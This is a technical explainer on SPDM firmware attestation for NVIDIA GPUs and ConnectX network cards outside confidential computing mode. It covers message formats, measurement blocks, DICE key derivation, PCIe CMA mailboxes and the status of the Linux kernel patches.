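# SPDM device attestation of GPUs and network cards outside confidential computing mode

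## What is device attestation, and why ask for it when confidential computing is off?

Device attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity and the firmware and settings it runs, for someone else to check. Firmware is the software that operates a piece of hardware, beneath the operating system. One standard for such statements by graphics processors (GPUs) and network cards is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF. NVIDIA presents GPU attestation largely as a check to run before sending sensitive data to a GPU in confidential computing, a mode that shields a job from the owner of the machine it runs on. But a card's firmware also matters to people who never turn that mode on.

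### Sixteen computers inside one server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 server holds eight B300 GPUs and eight ConnectX-8 network cards. Two Intel processors run the operating system and make up the part of the machine called the host. Two more network devices handle storage and management traffic. During a training job, the GPUs do the arithmetic and the ConnectX-8 cards exchange the results with other servers in the cluster. The cards connect directly to the GPUs over PCI Express, the standard bus for add-in hardware, so training data can travel between GPU and network without passing through the host's processors.

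Each of these sixteen devices is itself a computer. A typical NVIDIA chip contains between 10 and 40 small control processors, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). In a GPU, one of these is the GPU System Processor (GSP), which receives high-level commands from the host's driver and carries them out by setting the GPU's control registers. The GSP can access everything in the GPU, including its memory, so whoever controls the GSP's firmware more or less controls the GPU.

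That firmware reaches the GPU by two routes. The VBIOS is stored in flash memory on the GPU board, and the host driver sends the rest, called driver-loaded firmware, to the GPU at start-up. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traces the second route on the H100, a GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The driver passes the GSP's firmware to another small processor on the chip, which starts the GSP only after checking NVIDIA's signature.

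The network card is built similarly. NVIDIA's manual for the ConnectX-8 describes a 512-megabit flash chip for firmware, which can be updated from the host, the network or the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that manages the server. NVIDIA's network hardware can also include a programmable engine for handling traffic. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation*, this engine has its own small operating system and loads and unloads processes at the user's request.

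NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 firmware components for this one server, including the power supplies and drives, each with its own version. Six are on the tray that holds the GPUs and network cards.

The versions matter in practice. NVIDIA's change log for the same server describes a VBIOS defect in which a counter in the code that manages the links between GPUs could hang the GPU drivers after roughly 60 days of continuous running. A long training run can last that long. GPU tray release 1.4.30 fixed the defect but had three catalogued security vulnerabilities, which release 1.5.00 removed. All of these versions were official NVIDIA firmware, but an operator with thousands of such servers would want to know which of them still run the old code.

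### From a version number to evidence

Tampered firmware can report any version number its author chooses, so an operator can't verify a device's firmware just by querying its version. Attestation replaces that query with several safeguards, each of which closes a gap left by the one before.

Device attestation starts with the hash, a function that reduces a file of any size to a short value. Changing a single bit of the file changes the value, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same value. A measurement is either a hash of a piece of firmware or a short raw value that records a setting. The manufacturer publishes the measurement that a given release should produce, called the reference value, and anyone can compare a device's measurement with it.

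An unsigned measurement could come from anywhere, so the device signs it with a private key that never leaves the hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the measurement and that nobody has altered it since. But the public key might belong to a program posing as a GPU, so a certificate chain links it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs the next certificate, and so on down to the certificate for this particular device's key. Whoever checks the device needs only the root certificate in advance.

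An attacker could also save a genuine signed report, load different firmware, and present the old report. To prevent this, the request contains a nonce, a random number that the device has to include in what it signs.

Code inside the device also has to do the measuring. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document on attestation). Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the next stage, and so on, and no stage can change what the previous one recorded about it. The measurements and keys all depend on the hardware and fixed code at the start of this chain, which are called the root of trust. Nothing measures the root of trust, so a checker has to rely on the manufacturer's assurances about it. NVIDIA's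 devices have it either inside the chip or in a separate chip beside it. The ConnectX-8 keeps the key for its own root of trust in fuses on the chip.

The same document names the parties. The attester is the device that produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence's signature, certificates, freshness and measurements. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. In the example server, a GPU is an attester, a program run by the operator's security team might be the verifier, and the relying party could be the scheduler that decides whether the server gets the next job. One machine can be both verifier and relying party, but the two decisions are still separate, because valid evidence can show firmware that is too old for the job.

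Two more roles usually fall to the manufacturer: the endorser, who vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign, and the reference value provider. NVIDIA fills both roles for its network products and leaves others free to build verifiers, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Anyone who checks a ConnectX-8 therefore depends on NVIDIA for both the claim that the key belongs to a real card and the list of good values.

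A whole server is a composite device in the terminology of Birkholz and colleagues, and a verifier can judge it only by checking all its parts. Their example is a large router in which one main slot collects evidence from the others and adds its own statement about the layout. The layout matters for the DGX as well, because a verifier that does not know to expect sixteen devices will accept fifteen good reports without detecting that one is missing.

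### Why signed firmware still needs measuring

Many devices, including the H100 and the ConnectX-8, have secure boot, which means they refuse to run code that lacks a valid signature. Measured boot is a separate mechanism that records what code ran without blocking any of it. It is still useful when secure boot allows only NVIDIA's code to run, because it records which NVIDIA code ran.

A signature identifies who released a piece of code, but not what people have learned about that code since. Gu and colleagues note that secure boot shows that a GPU's firmware is authentic, but cannot guarantee that it has no vulnerabilities or that the manufacturer has not revoked it. If a device does not block downgrades, an attacker who controls the host can install an old signed version with a known vulnerability, without forging anything. Settings are another gap, since someone with access to the host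 can change a GPU's security configuration without changing its code.

A measurement lets the verifier tell one signed release from another and apply the current policy, even to a release that was acceptable when it was installed. Secure boot in turn supports measured boot by making it harder to replace the early code that takes the measurements.

### What the host's own boot record covers

Servers have long had measured boot for the host. The record sits in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only extend it, as TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* explains, by the rule

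PCR(new) = H(PCR(old) ‖ H(data))

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Suppose the host's firmware measures component A and then component B. The register then holds H(H(start ‖ H(A)) ‖ H(B)). Code that runs later can add to this but cannot remove A, and the reverse order gives a different result. A separate event log lists what went in, so that a verifier can repeat the calculation and see whether it arrives at the register's value.

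This record already partly covers the cards, and what it must include depends on which processor runs the code. Many cards carry an option ROM, a small driver that the host's processor runs during start-up so that it can use the card before the operating system loads. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) sets the rules for the TPM record on machines with UEFI, the standard form of host start-up firmware. It requires the host to measure these drivers into PCR[2]. For firmware that the card itself runs, the host "should" fetch and record SPDM measurements if the card can return them, with a note that a future revision may make this a requirement.

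Another clause does require measuring certain code that the host's processor never runs, but it applies to "non-host platforms" such as management controllers. The specification's definition of that term excludes peripherals, even ones with a powerful engine inside.

| Code | Runs on | Host boot record |
|---|---|---|
| Host start-up firmware | Host processor | PCR[0], required |
| Option ROM driver from an add-in card | Host processor | PCR[2], required |
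| Firmware in the flash of an add-in card with SPDM | The card | PCR[2], recommended |
| Driver-loaded GPU firmware | The GPU | Outside PCR[0–7] |

The last row holds because PCRs 0 to 7 record measurements from before the operating system starts, and the GPU driver delivers the GPU's firmware after that. The operating system could log the firmware file in registers of its own, but that would show what the host sent, which is weaker evidence than a signed statement from the GPU about what it runs.

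It is hard to tell how many server makers follow the recommendation in the third row. TianoCore, the project behind the widely used open-source UEFI code EDK II, described its SPDM measurement code as a prototype. The copy of EDK II that QEMU hosts now includes functions for it, but that doesn't mean vendors have enabled the feature. Even a host that records card firmware does so only once per boot. The Trusted Computing Group warns that components measured into PCR[2] may be updated while the operating system is running, which leaves the recorded value stale until the next boot. On a server that stays up for two months, the value could be stale for weeks, so finding out what a card is running now requires querying the card itself.

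### Confidential computing mode, and why it is often off

Confidential computing mode (CC mode) is a GPU setting that shields GPU memory and commands from the host and encrypts traffic between the GPU and a protected virtual machine. NVIDIA introduced it with Hopper. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the virtual machine and the GPU first use SPDM to agree on keys. They then exchange encrypted data through a staging buffer that the host can read but not decrypt. Access controls on the GPU block the host from most control registers and from a large part of the memory, for example 90 per cent. That memory stays unencrypted, on the assumption that prising open the chip package is impractical.

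An operator can have several reasons to leave confidential computing off. Encrypting, copying and decrypting every transfer reduces performance enough that researchers have begun to study how to recover it. The mode also requires a host processor that supports confidential virtual machines, through Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, and a GPU recent enough to offer it. When Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025, the Hopper release of the time also had support for multi-GPU jobs disabled, which would have ruled out the eight-GPU job described above. That limit may not apply to later releases or newer hardware.

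The simplest reason to leave confidential computing (CC) mode off is that a company may see little to gain from it. CC mode protects a tenant against whoever runs the machine, and a company that trains its own model on its own servers is both tenant and operator.

A company that leaves confidential computing off still has reason to worry about its firmware. An Open Compute Project (2020) document on attestation, with contributors from IBM and Microsoft, opens with the problem that cloud servers contain parts from many suppliers. It gives the example of checking whether a network adapter still contains the firmware its manufacturer installed. That check matters whether or not the server's job is secret. The next questions are whether a host can get signed firmware evidence from its GPUs and network cards without CC mode and, if so, what that evidence proves.

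## How does SPDM produce a signed measurement?

In confidential computing mode, a GPU and a virtual machine use SPDM to agree on encryption keys. SPDM also lets a device send signed measurements in unencrypted messages, so the protocol itself does not require confidential computing mode to be on for this.

SPDM's name for the side that sends requests is the requester, which can be the host, a management controller or a driver. The device that answers is the responder. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2024) sets out version 1.1 of the protocol, which NVIDIA uses for its network devices and which also appears in its sample GPU evidence. A full exchange has seven requests, each with its own response:

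| Request | Code | What the response supplies |
|---|---|---|
| GET_VERSION | 0x84 | The SPDM versions the device supports |
| GET_CAPABILITIES | 0xE1 | The device's optional features and time limits |
| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | 0xE3 | The signature and hash algorithms for the exchange |
| GET_DIGESTS | 0x81 | A hash of each certificate chain on the device |
| GET_CERTIFICATE | 0x82 | A certificate chain |
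| CHALLENGE | 0x83 | A signature that only the holder of the private key can make |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS | 0xE0 | The measurements, with a signature on request |

Every message starts with four bytes: the protocol version, a code for the message type, and two parameters whose meaning depends on the type. The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which two digits stand for one byte. A response's code is its request's code minus 0x80, so GET_MEASUREMENTS has the code 0xE0 and its response has 0x60.

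### Version, capabilities and algorithms

GET_VERSION always uses the version 1.0 format so that a device of any age can read it. The requester then picks a version that both sides support, usually the newest. GET_VERSION also clears anything the two sides had agreed before. After a firmware update, a device must ignore all other requests, or answer them with an error, until it receives a new GET_VERSION, so a requester can't continue an exchange that began before the update.

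GET_CAPABILITIES returns a set of flags. The important one here is a two-bit field, MEAS_CAP, with these values:

| MEAS_CAP | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 00 | The device does not report measurements |
| 01 | The device reports measurements but cannot sign them |
| 10 | The device reports measurements and can sign them |
| 11 | Reserved |

NVIDIA lists MEAS_CAP as 2 for its network devices, which is binary 10, so they can sign.

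A separate flag, MEAS_FRESH_CAP, is 1 if the device has to recompute its measurements for each request. If it is 0, the device may return values from its last reset. A requester that wants newer ones has to reset the device first. When the flag is 0, a nonce therefore shows that the signature is recent but not that the measurement is. For example, a card that started three weeks ago can sign today's nonce together with a hash it computed at startup.

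In the same response, the device gives its time limit for answering requests that need cryptography, as a power of two in microseconds. An exponent of 20, for instance, allows about a second. For simple requests, the limit is 100 milliseconds. A device that needs longer returns an error with a token, which the requester later sends back in a RESPOND_IF_READY message.

In NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, the requester lists the algorithms it supports and the device selects from them. In an example from DMTF, the requester supports the hash functions SHA-384 and SHA3-384 and the device supports SHA-256 and SHA-384, so the device selects SHA-384. The device also states which hash function it uses for its measurements, which can differ from the one both sides use for signatures. For its network devices, NVIDIA lists only SHA-384, which produces 48-byte hashes, and one signature algorithm, the elliptic-curve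 scheme ECDSA on the curve P-384, which produces 96-byte signatures.

### Whose key is it?

A device has up to eight slots for certificate chains. Slot 0 normally holds one from the start. The company that assembles the server can fill other slots, and so can the server's eventual owner, for example to mark a card as part of its fleet. Certificate chains are fairly large, so the requester first uses GET_DIGESTS to fetch a hash of each. If it recognises a hash from an earlier exchange, it can skip downloading that chain.

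Otherwise the requester sends GET_CERTIFICATE, several times if necessary. In DMTF's example, a device that can send only 2,048 bytes at once needs two requests to return a 2,560-byte chain. The last certificate in the chain contains the device's public key and can name the manufacturer, product and serial number. The requester then checks the chain back to its root.

Certificates are not secret, so a fake device could present a chain copied from a real one. To detect this, the requester sends a CHALLENGE message containing a 32-byte nonce, which the device signs with the private key that matches its certificate. The response also includes a hash of the certificate chain and, if the requester asks for it, a single hash over all of the device's measurements. Comparing the measurement hash with the one from the last check shows whether something has changed, but not which measurement changed.

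### What the signature covers

The second parameter of GET_MEASUREMENTS selects what the device returns. For 0, the device returns only the number of measurements, for 0xFF it returns all of them, and for any value in between it returns the measurement with that number. The requester sets one bit of the first parameter to ask for a signature. The request then also contains a 32-byte nonce and the number of the certificate slot whose key the device should use.

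The response contains the measurements, a 32-byte random number that the device chose, and up to 1,024 bytes of free-form data, which manufacturers can use for information that SPDM does not define. The signature comes last. To make it, the device joins the request and its own response, leaving out only the signature field, into a transcript called L1. It then computes

Signature = Sign(private key, H(L1))

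where H is the hash function from the negotiation. The requester builds its own transcript, L2, from what it sent and received, and checks the signature against H(L2). If anyone has changed a byte on the way, the two transcripts differ and the check fails. The nonce is part of the request, so the signature covers it, along with the free-form data.

The nonce protects the requester from old reports. The device also includes a random number of its own, because otherwise a requester could choose most of what the device signs and perhaps obtain a signature that it could misuse elsewhere.

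Signatures are slow compared with the rest of the exchange, so a requester can fetch several measurements without one and request a signature only on the last. That signature covers all of the requests and responses in order. But if the requester sends any other kind of message in between, both sides clear the transcript, and the signature won't cover the earlier measurements. A program that uses measurements before checking the final signature could therefore act on unsigned values.

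In version 1.1, the measurement signature covers only the measurement messages, not the negotiation of protocol version and algorithms. Someone who controls the connection could push both sides towards an older version or a weaker algorithm without invalidating the signature. The signature in the CHALLENGE response does cover the negotiation. DMTF therefore recommends that a requester complete a CHALLENGE before asking for measurements, or ask for them inside an encrypted session. By version 1.4, DMTF had added the negotiation to the measurement signature.

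| Signature | Covers the negotiation | Covers the certificate chain | Covers the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHALLENGE response, version 1.1 | Yes | Yes | Only a summary hash, on request |
| Measurement response, version 1.1 | No | No | Yes |
| Measurement response, version 1.4 | Yes | No | Yes |

The gap in version 1.1 probably matters little for NVIDIA's network devices. They list no command for opening an encrypted session but do support CHALLENGE. They also list only one hash function and one signature algorithm, so an attacker couldn't push them towards a weaker one.

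Because the version 1.1 signature is narrower, the request, response and certificate chain are enough to check it. A requester can store them and pass them to a verifier that took no part in the exchange. In version 1.4, the verifier would also need a copy of the negotiation. In either version, the verifier knows the evidence is recent only if it chose the nonce itself or trusts whoever did.

### Inside a measurement block

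The device reports each measurement in a block, with this layout:

| Byte | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 byte | Index, the measurement's number on this device |
| 1 | 1 byte | Format of the rest of the block (1 for DMTF's own) |
| 2–3 | 2 bytes | Size of the rest of the block |
| 4 | 1 byte | Value type |
| 5–6 | 2 bytes | Size of the value |
| 7 onwards | Varies | The value |

The value type packs two facts into one byte. Its top bit is 0 for a hash and 1 for a raw value. The other seven bits indicate what the device measured:

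| Type | What the device measured |
|---|---|
| 0 | Immutable code, fixed in the chip's read-only memory |
| 1 | Mutable firmware, which an update can replace |
| 2 | Hardware configuration, such as debug modes or settings fixed by the board's wiring |
| 3 | Firmware configuration, such as a security policy |
| 4 | A manifest, which describes what the other blocks contain |

A value type of 0x01 therefore marks a hash of mutable firmware, and 0x83 marks a firmware setting in raw form.

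A verifier can only check whether a hash matches a reference value, and a mismatch doesn't show what differs. Hashes suit firmware because they avoid sending the whole image in every report. Raw values suit settings and version numbers because a verifier can apply a rule, such as "debug mode must be off" or "version 12 or later", without a list of every acceptable value.

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), which covers version 1.4, reserves a few high measurement indices for fixed purposes but lets the manufacturer decide what 1 to 239 mean. Index 5 could be a bootloader on one device and a debug setting on another. A program that can check an SPDM signature from any device therefore still needs the manufacturer's documentation or reference values to interpret the measurements.

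### An NVIDIA request, byte by byte

NVIDIA's *Getting Started* is a guide to Corelib, software that collects evidence from GPUs of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper. Its sample output for a GPU has separate fields for the evidence, the certificate chain and the nonce. The sample shows only the first four characters of the evidence, "EeAB".

Those four characters are Base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary text. Each character stands for a number from 0 to 63, or six bits. Here E is 4, e is 30, A is 0 and B is 1:

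000100 011110 000000 000001

Regrouping the same 24 bits into bytes gives

00010001 11100000 00000001

which is 11 E0 01 in hexadecimal. These are the first bytes of a GET_MEASUREMENTS request, so NVIDIA's evidence starts with the question and not with the GPU's answer. That makes sense, since the signature covers both. The specification gives the layout of the rest:

| Byte | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
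| 0 | 11 | SPDM version 1.1 |
| 1 | E0 | GET_MEASUREMENTS |
| 2 | 01 | The requester wants a signature |
| 3 | Omitted from the sample | Which measurements (FF for all) |
| 4–35 | Omitted from the sample | The requester's 32-byte nonce |
| 36 | Omitted from the sample | Certificate slot |

The request is 37 bytes long. A request for unsigned measurements would be just the first four bytes, with 00 as the third.

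The nonce in NVIDIA's sample begins 89 67 1D and is 32 bytes long (64 hexadecimal digits), so it should fill bytes 4 to 35 of the evidence. A verifier should compare its own nonce with these bytes rather than with the separate nonce field in the output, because the GPU's signature does not cover that field and anyone could edit it.

The GPU's response starts at byte 37, presumably with 11 60. Suppose it contains a 64-byte hash of mutable firmware, as a function such as SHA-512 would produce. The block has four bytes of general description, three bytes for the value's type and size, and the hash itself:

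4 + 3 + 64 = 71 bytes

If this is the first measurement, its first seven bytes are

01 01 43 00 01 40 00

The index is 1 and the format is DMTF's. The next two bytes give the size of the rest of the block, low byte first, so 43 00 means 0x0043, or 67 bytes. The value type 01 marks a hash of mutable firmware, and 40 00 means the value is 64 bytes long. With SHA-384, the hash would take 48 bytes and the whole block 55.

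Signed evidence with this one measurement is still small. A response without free-form data has 42 bytes besides the measurements and signature, including the device's 32-byte random number. The 71-byte measurement and 96-byte signature bring the response to 209 bytes. With the request, the total is 246 bytes, or 328 characters in Base64. With ten such measurements, it would be 885 bytes. These totals exclude the certificate chain, which a verifier can store and reuse.

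### Why changed firmware gets a different key

A signature shows which key signed a report, but not whether the firmware using that key reported the correct hash. If an attacker replaces the firmware that answers SPDM requests, and the new firmware can use the same private key, it can sign a report containing the original firmware's hash. That report would have a valid signature, the correct nonce and a hash on the manufacturer's list.

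The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, prevents this by deriving the key from the code. SPDM does not require DICE, so the manufacturer can instead install a fixed key or have the device generate one. The number of stages varies between DICE designs. A device with two stages of changeable firmware, A and B, might start up as follows.

1. The chip contains a random secret, different in every chip, that only the code in its read-only memory can read. At each reset, this code hashes firmware A.
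2. The same code combines the secret with the hash to make a new secret, S₁ = F(chip secret, H(A)). F is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from S₁ to the chip secret. The code then locks the chip secret until the next reset and passes S₁ to firmware A.
3. Firmware A derives a key pair from S₁, which serves as the device's identity. The manufacturer did the same in the factory and signed a certificate for the public key.
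4. Firmware A hashes firmware B, computes S₂ = F(S₁, H(B)) and derives a second key pair from S₂. It uses the device's identity key to sign a certificate for this second key, and includes H(B) in the certificate.
5. Firmware A erases S₁ and the private identity key, and starts firmware B. Firmware B has only the second key, and signs SPDM measurements with it.

If an attacker changes one byte of firmware B, H(B) changes, which changes S₂ and therefore the signing key. The altered firmware can still put the original hash into its measurement block. But it has to sign the block with its new key, and the certificate for that key contains the hash of the altered code, because firmware A wrote the certificate before that code ran. The altered firmware can't recover the old key because that would require S₁, which is no longer available.

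Changing firmware A changes S₁ and therefore the device's identity key, which then no longer matches the manufacturer's certificate. As a result, the certificate chain for anything the altered firmware signs no longer leads back to the manufacturer.

For this to work, the verifier has to read the hashes in the certificates as well as check that the chain leads to the right root. Unless secure boot blocks an altered firmware B, an unaltered firmware A will start it and certify it. The resulting chain is valid, and only the hash inside it reveals the change. DICE also doesn't protect against an attacker who exploits a bug in the genuine firmware B while it is running, because that firmware already has the genuine key.

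Because the device's identity is tied to its code, an official update to firmware A changes that identity just as an attack would, and the manufacturer then has to certify the new key. This is a good reason to keep the first stage small and seldom change it.

### From version 1.0 to an ISO standard

Version 1.1 of SPDM assumed that the last certificate in the chain belonged to the device's long-term key, which doesn't suit DICE. Version 1.2 added alias certificates, which the device can issue for keys that depend on its firmware, and required every requester to accept them. DMTF's change log records several other changes that affect measurements:

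| Version | Date | Main changes for measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | October 2019 | First release |
| 1.1 | July 2020 | Manifests; encrypted sessions |
| 1.2 | November 2021 | Alias certificates; more value types; a standard field for debug and device modes; choice of hash or raw value |
| 1.3 | April 2023 | Running hashes with a log; a context field; notices when measurements change |
| 1.4 | May 2025 | Signature algorithms designed to resist quantum computers |

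The newer value types make it easier to write general rules. One is a security version number, which a manufacturer typically raises when it fixes a vulnerability. A verifier can require a minimum number instead of keeping a list of every acceptable hash. Another is the device-mode field, which has bits that can report whether invasive debugging has been used since the last reset or since the device left manufacturing. Such debugging can interfere with a running chip. Each of these bits has a corresponding bit that indicates whether the device can report that fact at all. A 0 for "debugging was active" is evidence that no debugging occurred only if the corresponding bit is 1.

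SPDM's running hashes, with their accompanying log, work like the registers in the host's TPM. They suit a device that loads pieces of firmware one after another, where the order may matter.

The context field is eight bytes that the requester fills in, perhaps with a job number, and the device repeats in its signed response. The field lengthens the signed request from 37 to 45 bytes, which is one reason a program that reads reports by fixed byte positions has to check the version byte first.

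Version 1.3 also lets a device notify a requester that a measurement has changed or is about to change. Before an update takes effect, the requester can ask for the new measurements. If it finds them unacceptable, it can end its session with the device, but it cannot stop the update this way.

A device that supports only version 1.1 has no standard way to use these additions. It can still report its debug setting as hardware configuration, for example, but the manufacturer decides how to encode the setting. The 11 at the start of NVIDIA's sample shows that the GPU exchange uses version 1.1, and according to NVIDIA's documentation, its network devices do too. DMTF still maintains version 1.1 and published a corrected edition, 1.1.4, in August 2024.

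SPDM also became an international standard in February 2026, when ISO and IEC published *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (ISO/IEC 25706:2026). The collection combines the main specification with three related ones on carrying and encrypting SPDM messages. DMTF wrote the text, and ISO and IEC adopted it through a procedure for existing industry specifications. The ISO text is probably based on version 1.3, because its table of contents includes the notices that came with that version but has no section on the quantum-resistant key exchange of version 1.4.

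### How long does an exchange take?

The best public timings predate most of the relevant hardware. They come from *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, for which Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023) emulated a device in QEMU because they could not buy a suitable one with SPDM. The device was a random number generator that appeared to the emulated computer as a PCI device, and a Linux driver acted as the requester. Both sides used SPDM 1.1 and the open-source library libspdm. The device signed with ECDSA on P-384, as NVIDIA's network cards do.

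The device held five measurements, each with 128 bytes of dummy data. The researchers ran each step 100 times on a desktop Intel processor with its variable-speed features switched off. These were the average processor times:

| Step | Requester | Emulated device |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching and checking the certificates | 17.4 ms | 0.017 ms |
| Five measurements in one request | 7.9 ms | 3.5 ms |
| Five measurements one at a time, with one signature at the end | 9.0 ms | 3.6 ms |
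| Agreeing on keys for an encrypted session | 13.5 ms | 10.1 ms |

Almost all of the measurement time was spent creating the signature on the device and checking it on the requester. Fetching the measurements one at a time took the device only 0.1 ms longer because it still signed only once. If it had signed all five responses, it would have taken closer to five times 3.5 ms.

Alves and colleagues give two figures for the whole start-up procedure, about 66 ms in one place and about 50 ms in another. In a second experiment, they added SPDM to an emulated hard drive and found that the computer took 66 ms longer to start. That matches the higher figure, but the match could be chance, because the computer's start-up times had a standard deviation of about a second over only 15 starts.

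An encrypted session can slow the hard drive much more than measurements do. With every transfer encrypted in software, its read speed in one test fell from 2.0 gigabytes per second to 28 megabytes per second. A requester that needs only signed measurements never has to open such a session, so it avoids this slowdown.

None of these figures predicts the speed of a real GPU or network card. The emulated device ran on a fast desktop processor, whereas a real one may sign on a small control processor, perhaps with dedicated circuits. The emulated device also did not hash firmware when it received a request, which a device that recomputes its measurements would have to do. The relative times on the requester's side are more likely to apply to real devices. Checking certificates took about twice as long as checking measurements, and a requester that recognises the certificate chain from GET_DIGESTS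 can skip the certificate check.

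## Who can ask a device for its measurements, and over which channel?

SPDM defines messages, and other standards define how to deliver them. In a typical server, four kinds of requester can reach a GPU or network card: the operating system, the platform firmware that starts before it, the BMC, and a library from the card's manufacturer.

| Requester | Channel | What it needs | What it can see | Who could interfere |
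|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A mailbox in the card's PCIe registers | SPDM code in the kernel | Any PCIe card with the mailbox, while the system runs | Whoever controls the kernel or the hypervisor beneath it |
| Platform firmware | The same mailbox | SPDM code in the start-up firmware | Cards present at boot, before their drivers load | Whoever can alter the host's firmware |
| BMC | MCTP, a protocol for management traffic | SPDM code in the BMC and a link to each card | Cards on that link, even when the host has crashed | Whoever controls the BMC |
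| Vendor library | The vendor's own driver | The driver and the library | That vendor's devices | Whoever has administrator rights on the host |

No requester can forge a device's signature, but any requester can refuse to ask, discard the answer, or substitute an answer from a different card. A remote verifier can rule out old or edited reports only if it chooses the nonce itself and receives the signed bytes. If the requester passes on only its own verdict, the verifier has to trust the requester completely. In several current implementations, the verifier does not choose the nonce, does not receive the signed bytes, or both.

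### CMA and the DOE mailbox

Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA) is the part of the PCI Express standard that defines how PCIe devices use SPDM. The messages travel through Data Object Exchange (DOE), a mailbox in the device's configuration space, which is the small set of registers the host reads at start-up to identify each card. The mailbox therefore works before the card's driver loads.

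The host writes a request into the mailbox four bytes at a time, then sets a bit to start the processing. Once the device has set a ready bit, the host reads the response, also four bytes at a time. Each message has an eight-byte header with its type and length. A signed GET_MEASUREMENTS request of 37 bytes comes to 45 with the header and 48 with padding, so it takes 12 writes. A 209-byte response with one measurement takes 55 reads, including the header and padding, which is fast enough for evidence, though the mailbox would be far too slow for training data.

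A valid certificate shows that some genuine device holds the key. The host also needs to know that the certificate belongs to the card in this particular slot. Version 6.1 of the PCIe standard therefore required the certificate to repeat the card's identity from configuration space: its vendor, device model and serial number, among other details. The kernel developer Wunner (2026), in *[PATCH v2 13/21] PCI/CMA*, wrote code to enforce this in Linux. (Linux developers propose changes by email in numbered sets, and this was patch 13 of 21 in a set's second version.) The code reads the card's registers and builds a line of text in this form:

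Vendor=1234:Device=1234:CC=123456:REV=12:SSVID=1234:SSID=1234:1234567890123456

The middle fields give the card's class, its revision, and the maker and model of the board. The last field is the serial number, which the code leaves out if the card does not report one. The check fails if the certificate does not contain exactly this text. A card can therefore use another card's certificate only if it also fakes that card's configuration space, in which case Linux would treat it as that card and offer it only that card's driver.

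Version 6.2 of the standard still requires the certificate to include whatever the system uses to choose a driver, but no longer defines the format. The working group dropped the definition because cards with reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) can change their identity while running, which seemed incompatible with a fixed name in a certificate, and it could not agree on a better rule. Wunner kept the older format because existing products follow it, and proposed authenticating an FPGA card again after each update.

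A second gap is that Wunner's code could not check whether the vendor named in a certificate is the one that signed it. The standard strongly recommends this check but does not define how a root certificate should identify its vendor. If a host trusts root certificates from two vendors, either vendor could sign a certificate for a card that claims to come from the other.

### What a reset erases

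Wunner (2026), in *[RFC v3 11/27] PCI/CMA* explains that a conventional reset restarts the whole card and erases its SPDM state. The same happens when a card returns from its deepest power-saving state, in which it has no main power. A function-level reset restarts only one of the functions a card offers to the host and leaves the SPDM state intact.

After a conventional reset, the host has to start again with GET_VERSION. It should also discard its earlier conclusions about the firmware, because the device may have loaded a new image from flash. Error recovery can reset a card at any time, even in a training cluster server that never goes to sleep.

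An ordinary program can't always repeat the exchange at the right moment. When a computer wakes from sleep, Linux lets drivers access their devices before interrupts work and before ordinary programs can run, so a program that handled SPDM would run too late. After an error, the program might be stored on a drive that has just been reset, or might need a network card that has just been reset to contact a verifier. Wunner concluded that the kernel itself has to contain SPDM code.

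### What has reached Linux

Three developers wrote the main patch sets. Wunner (2023), in *[PATCH 01/12] X.509*, began with CMA for ordinary PCIe devices, and Wunner (2024), in *[PATCH v2 00/18] PCI device authentication*, expanded it. Williams (2025), in *PCI/TSM*, set out a framework for confidential virtual machines. Francis (2026), in *[PATCH 00/18] lib: Rust implementation of SPDM*, rewrote the SPDM code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Francis chose Rust because the kernel would have to parse data from a possibly malicious device using a specification of about 250 pages.

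| Date | Patch set | Signed evidence for programs outside the kernel | Caller can choose the nonce | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2023 | Wunner, version 1 | No | No | No |
| 30 June 2024 | Wunner, version 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| December 2025 | Williams, PCI/TSM | No | No | Yes, for kernel 6.19 |
| 10 February 2026 | Francis, third draft | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 May 2026 | Francis, first formal version | No | No | No |

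A "yes" in the evidence column does not necessarily mean that the evidence includes firmware measurements. Wunner's original library, as described in *Re: [PATCH 07/12] spdm*, stopped at CHALLENGE and left measurements to future work. The 2024 version kept a log of the device's signatures so that a remote service could check them again. But *PCI Device Authentication & Encryption* (Poirier, December 2025) still listed measurements among the things to add.

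Francis cut the May 2026 version down to the smallest set that might be accepted. It also stops at CHALLENGE, and its only result is "authenticated". It doesn't check the certificate chain against a list of trusted roots. Francis intends programs outside the kernel to do that, but this version does not yet give them the certificates. "Authenticated" would therefore show only that the device holds the private key for whatever certificate it presented, which would also be true of a counterfeit card with a home-made chain. The February draft did export certificates and evidence, so exporting them is feasible and has only been postponed.

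Francis posted a second version, with 21 patches, on 23 June 2026, and it appears to be the latest. Braha (2026), in *Re: [PATCH v2 09/21] lib*, reported a fault in its build settings the same day. Francis (2026), in *Rust SPDM in the Kernel*, the abstract of a talk for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026, still planned to discuss the "next steps for getting it merged into mainline".

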